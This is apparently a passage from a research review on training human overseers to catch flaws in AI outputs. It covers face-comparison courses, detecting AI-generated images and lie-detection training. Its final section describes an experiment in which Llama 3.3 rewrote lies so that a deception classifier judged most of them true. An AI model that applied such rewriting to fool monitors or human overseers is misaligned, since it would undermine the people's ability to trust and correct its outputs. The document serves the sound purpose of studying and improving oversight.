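Professional expertise also may not transfer to a similar task. In *Expertise with unfamiliar objects is flexible to changes in task*, fingerprint examiners outperformed novices at comparing prints shown for only 0.4 seconds, but were about as accurate as novices at comparing upside-down faces. Both tasks involve deciding whether two images come from the same person, but the useful features differ. An employer who trains overseers to find one kind of flaw should therefore test them separately on any other kind they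 will have to catch.

### Four professional courses in comparing faces

Passport officers and police often decide whether two photographs show the same stranger. In one study, passport officers accepted 14% of fraudulent photo documents when the person presenting the document was standing in front of them. In another, they searched for a person among similar faces that software had selected and got more than half of their decisions wrong, as did untrained people. Agencies usually respond with training courses, and many treat attendance as evidence of competence.

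Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019), in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, reviewed 11 such courses from Australia, Finland, the United Kingdom, the United States and a private company. All of them taught facial anatomy, told trainees to compare faces feature by feature, and included exercises with feedback. Only two mentioned research on error rates, and fewer than half told trainees that the task is difficult. The researchers then tested four of the courses by comparing accuracy before and after training with that of a control group:

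| Course | Trainees | Control group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two one-hour online courses | 60 students | 30 students who took a workplace safety course | No gain on any of three tests |
| Half-day course in person | 204 staff of an Australian agency | 42 online workers who took a conflict resolution course | No gain on any of three tests |
| Three-day course in person | 32 UK police officers and staff | 20 students who took training already known not to work | Gains on two tests, none on realistic casework |

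The results for the one-hour courses were 33 to 111 times more likely if the training did nothing than if it improved accuracy. For the half-day course, they were 5 to 14 times more likely. The lack of improvement is therefore not just a matter of studies being too small to detect an effect. The half-day trainees had worked in face comparison for an average of seven years, and about half had taken an earlier course, but those who hadn't taken one didn't improve either.

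Even so, 93% of the half-day trainees believed the course had made them more accurate, compared with 31% of those who had studied conflict resolution. An agency that evaluated the course with a satisfaction survey would have judged it a success.

The three-day course introduced the slow, systematic method that forensic facial examiners use. Trainees improved slightly at comparing studio photographs taken on the same day, reaching 93%, and on a test that included upside-down faces. But on pairs like those in their work, such as a police photograph and a frame from a security camera, they scored 72% after training, while the untrained students scored 71%. Their ratings of how similar individual features looked also became no better at predicting whether two photographs showed the same person. Towler and colleagues suggest that the casework images may have been too poor to show the details the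 course taught people to compare.

Long experience does not make up for weak training in jobs that involve comparing faces. Towler and colleagues cite four studies of people who make quick, high-volume face comparisons, and none found that accuracy improved with years of service. Facial examiners do outperform novices. They receive more rigorous training, work under mentors and get more feedback, but they may also have been better at the task to begin with.

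### Six minutes on ears and facial marks

The courses told people to compare features but may not have told them which ones to prioritise. In earlier work, the same research group asked examiners and novices to rate the similarity of 11 features in pairs of faces. The examiners' ratings of ears and of marks such as scars and freckles best predicted whether two photographs showed the same person. Novices thought these features only moderately useful and relied more on the eyes and the shape of the face.

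Towler, Keshwa and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Feature Training Improves Face Matching Accuracy*, turned this finding into a lesson of about six minutes. Another group received an equally convincing lesson that recommended face shape and the mouth, the examiners' two least informative features. These are the results for 121 people on studio photographs:

| Lesson | Correct before | Correct after | Believed it had helped |
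|---|---|---|---|
| Ears and facial marks | 81% | 86% | 91% |
| Face shape and mouth | 81% | 74% | 86% |
| Conflict resolution | 79% | 76% | 31% |

The harmful lesson was almost as popular as the helpful one. The results also fit the reweighting formula, since the helpful lesson drew people's attention towards informative features and the harmful one drew it away. Further analysis attributed the gain to better discrimination rather than a different cut-off. The gain came mainly from pairs showing different people, which correspond to flawed outputs. An earlier experiment with 60 students also found a benefit, with the AUC rising from 0.83 to 0.88.

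When one photograph in each pair was of low quality, the lesson produced no clear overall gain. Both experiments tested people immediately after the lesson, so they do not show how long the benefit lasts. The participants were students and online workers, and professionals who already look at ears and marks might gain less. Still, the six-minute lesson on the right features produced a clearer improvement than half a day of general instruction.

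### Conditions that an employer can test

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying errors of judgment, while Gary Klein studied the successes of firefighters and other experts. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) agreed that people develop skilled intuition only if their environment contains valid cues and they have enough opportunity to learn them. Nurses in neonatal intensive care, for example, could sometimes detect an infection before blood tests did. Researchers identified the cues by asking the nurses about particular cases, then created a programme to teach the cues to new nurses. By contrast, experts who made long-term political forecasts did no better than ordinary newspaper readers, probably because there were no reliable cues to learn.

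An employer can therefore start by checking whether anyone can do the task. If the best available reviewers cannot tell flawed outputs from sound ones, even with unlimited time, practice on the same material is unlikely to help. Overseers may instead need more evidence, such as the sources behind a report's citations. However, a task may still be learnable even if current experts fail at it. People kept chickens for centuries before anyone discovered, in the 1920s, how to sex day-old chicks.

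A cue also has to be visible under working conditions. The employer can point it out to a few overseers and test whether they can use it on ordinary outputs at the normal pace. If they can't, a clearer display or more time may help more than a training course.

The cue must also be stable. Unlike chick anatomy, AI outputs change from year to year, and telltale faults in AI-generated images can disappear when the generator improves. Trainers can check whether a cue still works by testing overseers on outputs from a newer system than the one they practised on.

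Finally, overseers need truthful feedback, which ordinary work may not provide. Kahneman and Klein recall an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. An overseer can be similarly misled if colleagues rewrite every output the overseer flags without checking whether it was flawed, since each rewrite will look like confirmation. If nobody reviews the outputs the overseer passes, the overseer won't learn about missed flaws either.

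Planted errors can supply this feedback because the organiser knows the right answers, but overseers encounter them slowly during normal work. About 560 of the 1,121 hip X-rays in Chen and colleagues' estimate show fractures. If one output in 20 contained a planted error, an overseer would have to review about 11,200 outputs to see that many errors. At ten minutes each, this would take almost 1,900 hours. A separate practice set in which half the outputs are flawed would reduce the time to about 190 hours. The X-rays need only 52 minutes because people can judge an X-ray in seconds but have to read a document.

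## Training people to recognise AI-generated images

Researchers have tested training people more directly with AI-generated images than with any other kind of AI output. They know the right answers because the fake images come from a generator and the real ones from a camera. In most experiments, people look at a portrait and say whether it shows a real person. Flagging an AI-generated image is a hit, and flagging a real photograph is a false alarm. The task differs somewhat from oversight, because an overseer usually knows that an AI made the output and has to judge whether it is acceptable. But both involve finding small faults in something that looks right.

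Untrained people can do worse than chance. In *AI Hyperrealism*, Miller, Steward and colleagues found that people judged AI-generated white faces to be human more often than they did actual human faces. Generators tend to produce average, well-proportioned faces, and people take these qualities as signs of a real person when they are signs of a generated one. Their d′ is therefore negative, and they would do better if they reversed every answer.

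### Five minutes of examples and feedback

Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, used faces from StyleGAN3, a face generator released in 2021. Their training took about five minutes. Participants saw six AI-generated faces with a caption pointing out a fault in each, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or hair that met the skin oddly. They then judged ten faces, learned after each one whether they were right, and looked at the examples again. Some participants were ordinary members of the public and others had exceptional face recognition:

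| Group | AI faces flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, untrained | 31% | −0.49 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary, trained | 51% | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| Exceptional, untrained | 41% | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Exceptional, trained | 64% | 0.74 | −0.02 |

Training raised the share of AI faces that ordinary participants flagged from 31% to 51%, but the averages for d′ and c imply that the share of real faces they flagged also rose, from about 46% to about 51%. Trained participants no longer judged AI faces to be real more often than real faces, but they still could not tell the two apart better than chance. Participants with exceptional face recognition benefited more clearly, catching many more AI faces while their false-alarm rate stayed at about 37%.

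In a second experiment, new participants saw one real and one AI-generated face and had to say which was which. Trained ordinary participants were right 48% of the time, compared with 42% for untrained ones. Among people with exceptional face recognition, the figures were 64% with training and 54% without. Because participants had to choose between two faces, these differences can't be explained solely by a change in how readily people call a face AI-generated.

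The trained and untrained groups contained different people, so part of the gap may come from who was in each group. Trained participants also took almost twice as long over each face in the first experiment, which may partly explain why they did better. However, slower participants in the untrained groups were not significantly more accurate than faster ones.

### Thirty-two intelligence analysts

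Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*, tested 32 US government analysts who check images as part of their work. The analysts judged whether portraits, full-length pictures and pictures of groups were real or AI-generated. The AI images came from 2024 systems such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, which generate pictures from written descriptions.

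An expert gave the analysts a 30-minute presentation with 50 AI-generated images and seven real ones. It covered faults in anatomy, visual style, how objects work, physics and cultural detail. The real photographs contained ordinary defects, such as those left by file compression, to teach analysts that a defect does not prove an image is fake. Each analyst judged 40 images before the presentation and 40 different ones afterwards. Half started with image set A and half with set B.

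The study reports that accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72%, mostly because analysts rejected fewer real photographs. Those figures come from a term in the statistical model that mainly compares the two sets of images, not performance before and after training. Suppose training did nothing and set A was 5 points easier. Analysts who moved from A to B would lose 5 points, those who moved from B to A would gain 5, and the term would show a training effect of 10 points. Averaging the two groups removes the difference between the sets:

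| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| All images judged correctly | 70% | 75.5% |
| AI images flagged | 77.5% | 85.5% |
| Real images accepted | 64% | 67% |

The gain was therefore about 5.5 points, mostly from catching more AI images. The study's signal detection analysis, which does average the two groups, supports this reading. In that analysis, d′ rose by 0.36, while c fell by a non-significant 0.12. This is still a good result for half an hour of training, because the analysts caught more fakes without rejecting more real photographs. But the reported 40-point gain on portraits comes from the same term in the model and is no more reliable.

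All the analysts received the training, so practice on the first 40 images might explain some of the improvement. Their written comments suggest they also learned what to look for. Before training, they often named only a body part, such as "fingers", or said something looked off. Afterwards, more of them identified a particular fault. One wrote that "chair seats don't levitate, usually".

### Training matched to the generator

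Different generators make different mistakes. For *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), five annotators examined 100 faces from each of five generators and recorded the visible faults. These are some of the results for three of them:

| Fault | StyleGAN3 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal teeth | 20–50% | None | None |
| Mismatched earrings, where present | Over 50% | 20–50% | None |
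| Lopsided glasses, where present | Over 50% | None | None |
| Abnormal skin pattern | Over 50% | Over 50% | None |
| Overly perfect look | None | Over 50% | Over 50% |

The researchers then assigned 524 people to one of the five generators and one of two courses. The general course covered faults from all five generators in a five-minute video and ten practice questions. The matched course covered only the assigned generator, in a video of one to three minutes and five questions. Before and after training, participants judged ten single images and ten pairs. Accuracy on the single images changed as follows:

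| Generator | General course | Matched course |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 56.5% → 67.6% | 58.0% → 68.4% |
| StyleGAN3 | 65.3% → 72.0% | 65.1% → 79.2% |
| GRAM-HD | 72.8% → 77.3% | 70.0% → 83.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 88.0% → 81.2% | 89.4% → 97.4% |
| GPT-5 | 75.1% → 75.7% | 82.0% → 93.9% |

The general course lowered accuracy on Stable Diffusion images by 6.8 points. Participants were already catching more than 90% of these fakes, so they had little to gain from a list of other generators' faults, and they began to mistake more real photographs for fakes. On GPT-5 images, they caught more fakes after the general course but also mistook more real faces for fakes, so their accuracy barely changed. None of the matched courses significantly increased false alarms.

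Guo and colleagues had no untrained group, and they do not describe swapping the test images between participants. The images in the second test may therefore have been easier or harder than those in the first. Any such difference would affect the size of each gain but not the comparison between the courses, because people assigned to the same generator saw the same images whichever course they took. The advantage of the matched course was clearest for Stable Diffusion (14.8 points) and GPT-5 (11.3 points). For the three older kinds of generator, the differences in gain between the courses were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

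The choice of test images can matter as much as the generator. When untrained people had to choose between a StyleGAN3 face and a real one, ordinary participants in Gray and colleagues' study were right 42% of the time, compared with about 67% in Guo and colleagues' study. Gray and colleagues had left out faces with glasses, which are among the easiest StyleGAN3 images to recognise, and a fraudster choosing a profile picture could also avoid them.

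### Advice that failed or raised suspicion

*Testing human ability to detect 'deepfake' images of human faces* (Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg, 2023) tested three simple interventions with StyleGAN2 faces. One group saw AI-generated faces labelled as such, another read advice about common faults, and a third read the advice and received reminders during the test. None did significantly better than an untrained group. Overall accuracy was 62%, but it ranged from 30% to 85% depending on the image. For one image in five, most participants answered wrongly. No group received worked examples, which would show a fake face and explain what is wrong with it.

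Chen, Seo and colleagues, in *A Study of Training Strategies on Enhancing Human Detection of AI-Synthesized Faces*, gave 237 people two training sessions. One group studied enlarged examples of faults in accessories, skin and backgrounds. Another saw real faces followed by an AI-generated face that combined their features, and a third did both. All three groups became better at catching fakes. But after the second session, the group that had studied only faults tended to mistake more real faces for fakes. The other groups did not, probably because they had also seen faces they knew to be real.

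Kamali and colleagues report that training in this experiment raised accuracy on fake faces by nearly 20 percentage points and lowered it on real ones by 5. This trade-off is worthwhile when half the images are fake, as they were in the test. If only 1% were fake, people would wrongly reject about 25 more real photographs for each extra fake they caught.

Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, compared five short lessons with no lesson at all. After exclusions, they had 1,112 participants, who each judged ten AI-generated and five real images:

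| Lesson | AI images flagged | Real images accepted | AI images flagged two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 84% | 64% |
| Written descriptions of five kinds of fault | 69% | 83% | 68% |
| The same text with an explained example of each | 74% | 80% | 68% |
| A game of finding the fault in each example | 66% | 81% | 62% |
| Ten judgments with feedback but no explanation | 60% | 84% | 64% |
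| An account of how image generators work | 64% | 84% | 64% |

Only the written descriptions and the explained examples significantly increased the share of AI images that people caught. Geissler and colleagues conclude that none of the lessons made people more suspicious of real images, but their results don't settle this. For the explained examples, the data are compatible with anything from a slight rise in accuracy on real images to a drop of about 9 points.

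Part of the 13-point gain from explained examples may have come from a greater readiness to call images fake. Based on the group averages, d′, the signal detection measure of how well people tell fake images from real ones, was about 1.28 without a lesson, 1.44 with text and 1.49 with examples. An untrained group that flagged real images as often as the group with examples would have caught about 67% of the fakes. So roughly 6 of the 13 points could have come from this readiness and 7 from better discrimination. These estimates are rough because each person saw only five real images, but they suggest that the pictures added less to the text than the hit rates imply.

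### Real images, explained examples and matching faults

The clearest reason some training works better is that the faults people study match the faults in the test. Guo and colleagues randomly assigned people to lessons that differed in how well they matched the test, and tested everyone on the same images. A matched lesson worked better even though it was shorter and had half as many practice questions.

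The evidence for including real images is weaker. Including them fits the results of Chen, Seo and colleagues, and the analysts who learned that real photographs have defects too did not raise more false alarms afterwards. But it is not enough on its own, since Geissler and colleagues' feedback lesson contained five real and five AI-generated images and had almost no effect. Ten images are also very few for learning by trial and error, whereas the novices who learned to find broken hips on X-rays practised on hundreds.

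Explaining which feature matters can make up for having few examples, as the one-minute rule for sexing chicks did. Written advice alone worked in Geissler and colleagues' study but not in Bray and colleagues', perhaps because the images had different faults. A reader can picture merged fingers or a floating saucer from a description, but a slight irregularity in the skin of a StyleGAN2 face is harder to describe, so people may need to see an example.

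How people use an example also seems to matter. Players of the game saw the same pictures and descriptions as the people who received explained examples, but had to find each fault themselves within 30 seconds. The players did not do significantly better than people without a lesson. An organiser who wants an engaging course could explain the examples first and then use the game for practice.

### Training on the whole face

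Two recent programmes teach people to use their overall impression of a face instead of searching for faults. The Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026) describes training on six qualities. AI-generated faces tend to be more symmetrical, proportional and attractive than real ones, but less distinctive, memorable and expressive. The training directly addresses the cause of negative d′ by teaching people to treat an average-looking face as a sign that the image is AI-generated rather than real.

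Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* reports that accuracy in spotting AI faces almost doubled after training. A Canadian team then repeated the training with new participants. MacLaurin (2026), in *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud*, reports that their accuracy rose by nearly 30 per cent in less than an hour and that they became faster. In Gray and colleagues' study, trained participants were slower than untrained ones, so judging by overall impression may suit overseers with little time better than searching for faults. These accounts give no separate figure for real faces, so participants may also have mistaken more real faces for AI ones.

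The other programme, DISCERN-AI, takes 15 to 20 minutes. The University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026) explains that it begins with the features that mislead people, such as proportion and familiarity. Participants then practise on real and AI-generated faces, in blocks that each cover one feature, and learn after each guess whether they were right. Some blocks cover features that people wrongly think are useful, such as smooth skin.

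*Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* reports four experiments on DISCERN-AI, with 661 people in total. In each, untrained participants scored below chance and trained participants scored above it. Three of the experiments included a group that did an unrelated task instead of the training, so retaking a test cannot explain the difference. Ordinary participants in Gray and colleagues' study only reached chance after training, but they judged StyleGAN3 faces, while DISCERN-AI used StyleGAN2, so comparing the results cannot show which training is better.

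### Weeks and months later

The best evidence that the effects of training last comes from DISCERN-AI. In two of its experiments, people who took a shortened version of the training still performed above chance 20 days later, while those who had done an unrelated task did not.

Geissler and colleagues found no significant benefit two weeks after the lesson. People who had seen explained examples caught 68% of AI images, compared with 64% for people who had no lesson. The lesson was five pages long and included no practice, which may explain why much of the benefit disappeared. About 30% of participants did not return.

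Guo and colleagues retested 342 of their 524 participants five months later. Accuracy did not fall significantly for any generator or course, with changes ranging from a loss of 7.3 points to a gain of 6.4. This is encouraging but does not establish that the training lasted. The main retest used the same images as the test straight after training, and each comparison involved only about 34 people, so a moderate decline could have gone unnoticed. People who had found the training useful may have been more willing to return. The researchers also had no untrained group, so they could not separate the effect of the course from that of five months of seeing AI images elsewhere. Participants performed similarly on some new images, but these were not matched in difficulty to the earlier ones.

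### When the fault disappears

Scientific American points out that a software update or a different prompt can remove the faults people have learned to look for. Guo and colleagues' sample of GPT-5 faces, for example, had no lopsided glasses or extra teeth.

An overseer who has learned a cue that generators no longer produce may be worse at spotting AI images than if they had never learned it. Suppose an overseer relies on an old fault with a d′ of 1.5 and a general impression with a d′ of 0.8, and weights each in proportion to its d′. If the two vary independently, the combined d′ is 1.7. When a new generator stops producing the fault, the combined d′ falls to 0.38, less than half the 0.8 from the general impression alone. Real people still have crooked teeth and odd earrings, so checking for them now only adds noise. The overseer may also take the absence of the old fault as a sign that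 an image is real.

None of these experiments trained people on one generator and then tested them on a later one that no longer made the same mistakes. The closest evidence comes from generators with similar faults. Geissler and colleagues took most of their examples from DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image generator, but their test also included images from Midjourney and fakes that had spread online. Chen, Seo and colleagues took their training examples from StyleGAN3 and tested people on StyleGAN2 as well. Studying both the faults and the way real faces are combined showed some promise for faces without obvious faults. Both results suggest that training can transfer between generators, but only where the old cues still apply at least partly.

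Overall impressions may stay useful as cues for longer than individual faults, because generators learn what faces have in common and so tend towards the average. The overly perfect look of many Stable Diffusion and GPT-5 faces fits this. But the Australian researchers have shown only that their training works for StyleGAN faces, and say they still need to test it on others. A user could also ask a newer generator for an asymmetrical, memorable face.

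Images from newer generators can be easier to recognise than those from older ones. Before training, Guo and colleagues' participants did much better on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) and GPT-5 (2025) than on images from StyleGAN2 (2020). Yet in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), people were barely above chance with AI portraits and improved little over repeated sessions, even though many were probably familiar with AI. An employer therefore cannot judge from a generator's age whether an old training course still works, and has to retest overseers on images from the generator now in use.

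## Training people to recognise deception

People who learn to spot AI-generated images look for faults the generator leaves behind. Lie-detection courses similarly assume that lying leaves traces in a person's face, voice or words. Researchers have tested these courses for decades, and the results give some idea of what a course in catching deceptive AI outputs could achieve.

Deception is an attempt to make somebody believe something false, so a witness who misremembers the colour of a car is mistaken but not deceptive. A seller who mentions that a car has had only one owner, but not that the owner was a taxi company, deceives the buyer with a true statement. People can look for deception either by judging whether a statement is detailed, consistent and supported by other evidence, or by watching the speaker for signs such as nervousness.

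Training people to catch lies makes sense only if lying leaves cues, the cues are strong enough to be useful, people can learn them, and what people learn works on new speakers and topics. The evidence for each of these conditions is weaker than most people expect.

### Lie detection without training

*Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports in which 24,483 people judged, without training or aids, whether others were lying. The judges were right 54% of the time. They recognised 47% of lies and 61% of truths, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.20 and a c of about 0.18. The reviewers of AI-scored teaching videos had a d′ more than five times as high. The positive c means the judges were reluctant to call a statement a lie, which is sensible in ordinary life, where most statements are honest.

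### Weak cues

Several theories hold that lying feels different from telling the truth. A liar may be afraid, feel guilty or have to work harder to keep a story straight, and these states may show in the liar's behaviour. Levine (2018), in *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research*, argues against such theories by comparing reviews of the evidence. One review, from 2003, covered 26 cues that researchers had each studied at least ten times. These are some of them:

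| Cue | Studies | Difference between lies and truths, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Number of details | 24 | −0.30 |
| Sounding uncertain | 10 | +0.30 |
| Seeming nervous | 16 | +0.27 |
| Vocal pitch | 21 | +0.21 |
| Fidgeting | 14 | +0.16 |
| Eye contact | 32 | +0.01 |
| Smiling | 27 | 0.00 |

Liars and truth-tellers hardly differ in how much eye contact they make, though people around the world believe that liars avoid it. Even the best cues are weak. Someone who relied only on the number of details in a statement would classify about 56% of statements correctly if half were lies. Eight of the 26 differences between liars and truth-tellers were statistically significant. If those eight cues were independent, a person who measured them perfectly and weighted them ideally would have a d′ of about 0.65 and be right 63% of the time. The real limit is probably lower because the cues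 are related. For example, a nervous speaker is likely both to fidget and to speak at a higher pitch.

Defenders of cues can cite a 2014 review by Hartwig and Bond, which found that all the cues in a single study, used together, classified 67.9% of statements correctly on average. Levine replies that the statistical software selected whichever cues happened to separate lies from truths in each study, and that different cues would have worked in the next one.

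His own experiments show how this can happen. He and his colleagues taught one group four cues that earlier research had linked to lying, and another group four cues without such a link. The group taught the linked cues did worst, even worse than people with no training. In the recordings they judged, three of those four cues were associated with telling the truth. The recordings featured only two speakers, so such a clear reversal may be unusual. But the speakers differed from each other much more than their lies differed from their truths, so a cue that works for one speaker can easily mislead someone judging another.

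Software has the same difficulty. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on 4,542 written accounts of real and invented personal experiences. It correctly classified 78% of new accounts from the same collection, so the words did contain useful cues. Its accuracy was only 51% to 59% on hotel reviews, opinions, stated intentions and court testimony, so most of what it had learned did not transfer to other kinds of statement.

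### What lie-detection courses change

*Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) combined 30 studies that compared trained people with a control group. Training raised overall accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations. In the 11 studies that gave separate results for lies and truths, accuracy rose by 0.42 on lies but only 0.06 on truths. Courses on what people said worked better than courses on body language or tone of voice.

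The large gain in accuracy on lies, with almost none on truths, suggests that training made people both more suspicious and better at telling lies from truths, because suspicion alone would have lowered accuracy on truths. Hauch and colleagues also found that courses teaching signs of honesty instead of signs of lying improved accuracy only on truths. The signs a course teaches therefore seem to influence which verdict people favour.

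Levine quotes percentages from earlier research that make it possible to estimate the mixture:

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Lies recognised | 49% | 55% |
| Truths recognised | 58% | 56% |
| d′ | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| c | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The trained group caught 55% of lies, 6 points more than the untrained group, but it also disbelieved 44% of truths. An untrained group that disbelieved as many truths would have caught about 51% of lies, so greater suspicion explains about 2 of the 6 points and better discrimination about 4. Training therefore seems to have made people slightly better at telling lies from truths, although Levine suggests it may only make them more cynical. The improvement would be of little use at work. If 100 of 10,000 statements were lies, the trained group would catch 55 of them and disbelieve 4,356 true statements.

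Some of even this gain may come from paying closer attention, which any course might encourage. To test this, Levine and his colleagues taught one group cues that the researchers had found in the recordings used for the test, and taught another group useless cues. The first group was right 58% of the time, compared with 56% for the second and 50% for people without training. Both courses made people much more likely to call a statement a lie.

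A well-known type of training teaches people to notice micro-expressions, very brief facial expressions that supposedly reveal a hidden emotion. In *A test of the micro-expressions training tool*, Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues randomly assigned 90 people to this training, a fake course or no training, and showed each person five videos. Those trained on micro-expressions were no better than the others at telling lies from truths. With only five videos per person, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but not a very large one.

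Matsumoto and colleagues (2012) had better results when they taught people to use both verbal and nonverbal cues. Accuracy rose on truths as well as lies, so greater suspicion cannot explain the improvement. But in the same experiment, people improved only on videos about mock crimes, not on videos in which speakers gave opinions.

### Knowing a cue and using it

Verbal cues are the most promising, but people find them hard to apply. *Veracity Judgments Based on Complications* (Deeb, Vrij and colleagues, 2024) taught 38 people to look for complications, which are events that make a situation harder than it needed to be, such as a blocked road or a broken air conditioner. Honest people tend to mention these because they remember them, while liars prefer to keep their stories simple. The trainees practised on 12 transcripts with an answer key, then found 67% of the complications in a practice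 test.

In the main test, the trained participants found only 29% of the complications, and most of the passages they highlighted were not complications. Their d′ was 0.02, where 0 is chance, compared with −0.01 for 49 people without training. Yet they rated their understanding of complications at 5.1 out of 7 and believed looking for them had helped.

Poor spotting may only partly explain why the trainees did not beat chance. They highlighted an average of 26 supposed complications in the true transcripts and 13 in the false ones. If they had called the transcripts with the most highlights true, they might have beaten chance. They seem to have given this cue too little weight when they reached a verdict. A course for overseers may therefore need to teach people how to combine what they notice into a decision, and to test that skill separately.

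*I Told You So!* (Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer, 2026) tested what people already knew about verbal cues to deception. 246 people said whether liars use each of 17 cues more often, less often or as often as truth-tellers, then rated the credibility of four true and four invented stories. On average, they were right about 5.5 of the 17 cues. Those who knew more gave slightly higher ratings to true stories (a correlation of 0.14), but not lower ratings to false ones. Bogaard and colleagues suggest this is because most valid verbal cues are signs of honesty. Someone who knows them can recognise a typical true story, but false stories have less in common.

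The benefit was very small even for truths. A correlation of 0.14 means knowledge accounted for about 2% of the variation in people's ratings. When people had to choose between "truthful" and "deceptive", knowledge did not significantly improve their accuracy on either kind of story. Whether they watched a video, heard the audio or read a transcript also made no significant difference.

### Experienced investigators

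Police officers get far more practice than people who take a short course, but they rarely find out for certain who was lying. In *He's Guilty!*, Meissner and Kassin (2002) showed 44 American and Canadian investigators videos of eight suspects, four guilty and four innocent, who all denied a crime. The study compared the investigators with 20 untrained students and 20 students trained to look for signs of deception. The investigators were no better at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones, but they were more likely to judge a suspect deceitful and more confident in their judgments.

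The videos came from an earlier experiment that Kassin and Fong reported in *I'm Innocent!*, in which 16 people committed either a mock crime or a similar but innocent act and were then interrogated. According to Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005), people trained in a method widely used by American police were less accurate in that experiment than untrained people, but more confident. Because the two studies used the same suspects, they don't provide independent evidence about how training affects accuracy.

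Investigators may have good reason to be suspicious at work if most of the people they question are guilty. However, Meissner and Kassin point out that an investigator's first judgment of a person can decide whether that person is interrogated as a suspect. An officer who is wrong but confident may press an innocent person to confess. Similarly, an overseer who has reviewed many bad outputs may become quicker to reject the next one without becoming better at judging it.

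### Games against false news

Training people to recognise false news is closer to AI oversight, because they judge a written claim without seeing its author. In the online game Bad News, players try to gain followers by spreading misinformation, and learn six techniques for doing so, such as using emotional language, inventing conspiracies and impersonating other people. The designers compare the game to a vaccine, because it exposes people to a weakened form of misinformation so that they can resist it later.

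Early evaluations of the game Bad News mostly compared average reliability ratings before and after play, which mixes discrimination (the ability to tell true news from false) with general suspicion. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, used ROC curves to reanalyse five studies of Bad News and a similar game, Go Viral!. Where the true and false items were comparable, neither game improved discrimination, but players became more inclined to call all news false, including true news. They may have needed less suspicion to call an item false, or every item may have looked more suspicious to them.

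Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, collected the results of other experiments analysed in the same way. These are some of the changes from before the game to afterwards, in standard deviations:

| Experiment | People | Discrimination | Readiness to call news false |
|---|---|---|---|
| First evaluation, 2019 | About 14,000 | +0.17 | +0.40 |
| Online participants, 2022 | 1,216 | +0.02 | +0.37 |
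| Indian participants, 2023 | 1,002 | +0.45 | +0.15 |
| Game alone, 2024 | 2,558 in both groups | −0.05 | +0.35 |
| Game and feedback exercises, 2024 | 2,558 in both groups | +0.06 | +0.16 |

In the 2022 experiment, how well the game appeared to work depended on the measure. Scimex's *Could an online game help to discern fake news from real?* presented the research that includes this experiment as evidence that 15 minutes of play increased resistance to misinformation. Players became less willing to believe false posts, but the ROC analysis showed almost no improvement in their ability to tell false posts from true ones.

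The two apparent successes in the table have other explanations. In the first evaluation, the true headlines were so well known that people gave them nearly the highest possible rating from the start, which makes a fair comparison impossible. In the Indian experiment, everyone saw the same headlines before the game and a different set afterwards, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the experiment with 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets for half of them. Neither the participants' ability to tell true news from false nor their readiness to call news false changed significantly.

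Feedback might help, as it did for people learning to read X-rays. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues added exercises with feedback to the game, which produced the small gain in the last row of the table. But in *Effects of inductive learning and gamification on news veracity discernment*, Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke (2023) found that people who practised on many true and false news items with feedback did no better than people who had no practice. One likely reason is that false headlines have less in common with each other than X-rays of broken hips do, so learning that one headline is false does little to help people judge the next.

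### Signs of honesty in AI text

An AI that produces text has no face or voice that could show nervousness. The usual reasons to expect cues to deception, such as fear, guilt and the effort of inventing a story, are also specific to people. Even the better verbal cues depend on human memory. An honest witness can describe sights and sounds from having been there, but an AI that summarises a report has no such experience to recall, even when its summary is accurate.

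An experiment published by Pfründer and colleagues in October 2026 suggests that these cues could even mislead an overseer. They asked people and Llama 3.3, an open language model released in 2024, to rewrite statements that their classifier had judged correctly and with confidence. The rewrites had to change the classifier's verdict while keeping each statement's meaning. Both the people and the model had up to ten attempts, and saw the classifier's new verdict and confidence after each one.

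| | People | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Lies that the classifier then judged true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Truths that the classifier then judged deceptive | 52.2% | 4.2% |

People added signs of real experience, such as sensory detail, to make a lie seem true, and removed them to make a truth seem false. Llama 3.3's versions scored higher on these signs in both cases. Even when the researchers asked it only to paraphrase, without mentioning deception, the classifier judged 35% of the lies true after a single attempt. This is a reason to be wary of advice from automated lie detectors. It also suggests that an overseer who treats vivid, confident writing as a sign of honesty will tend to trust AI text regardless of its content. However, Llama 3.3 is an old model, and newer ones may be better at making a true statement seem false.

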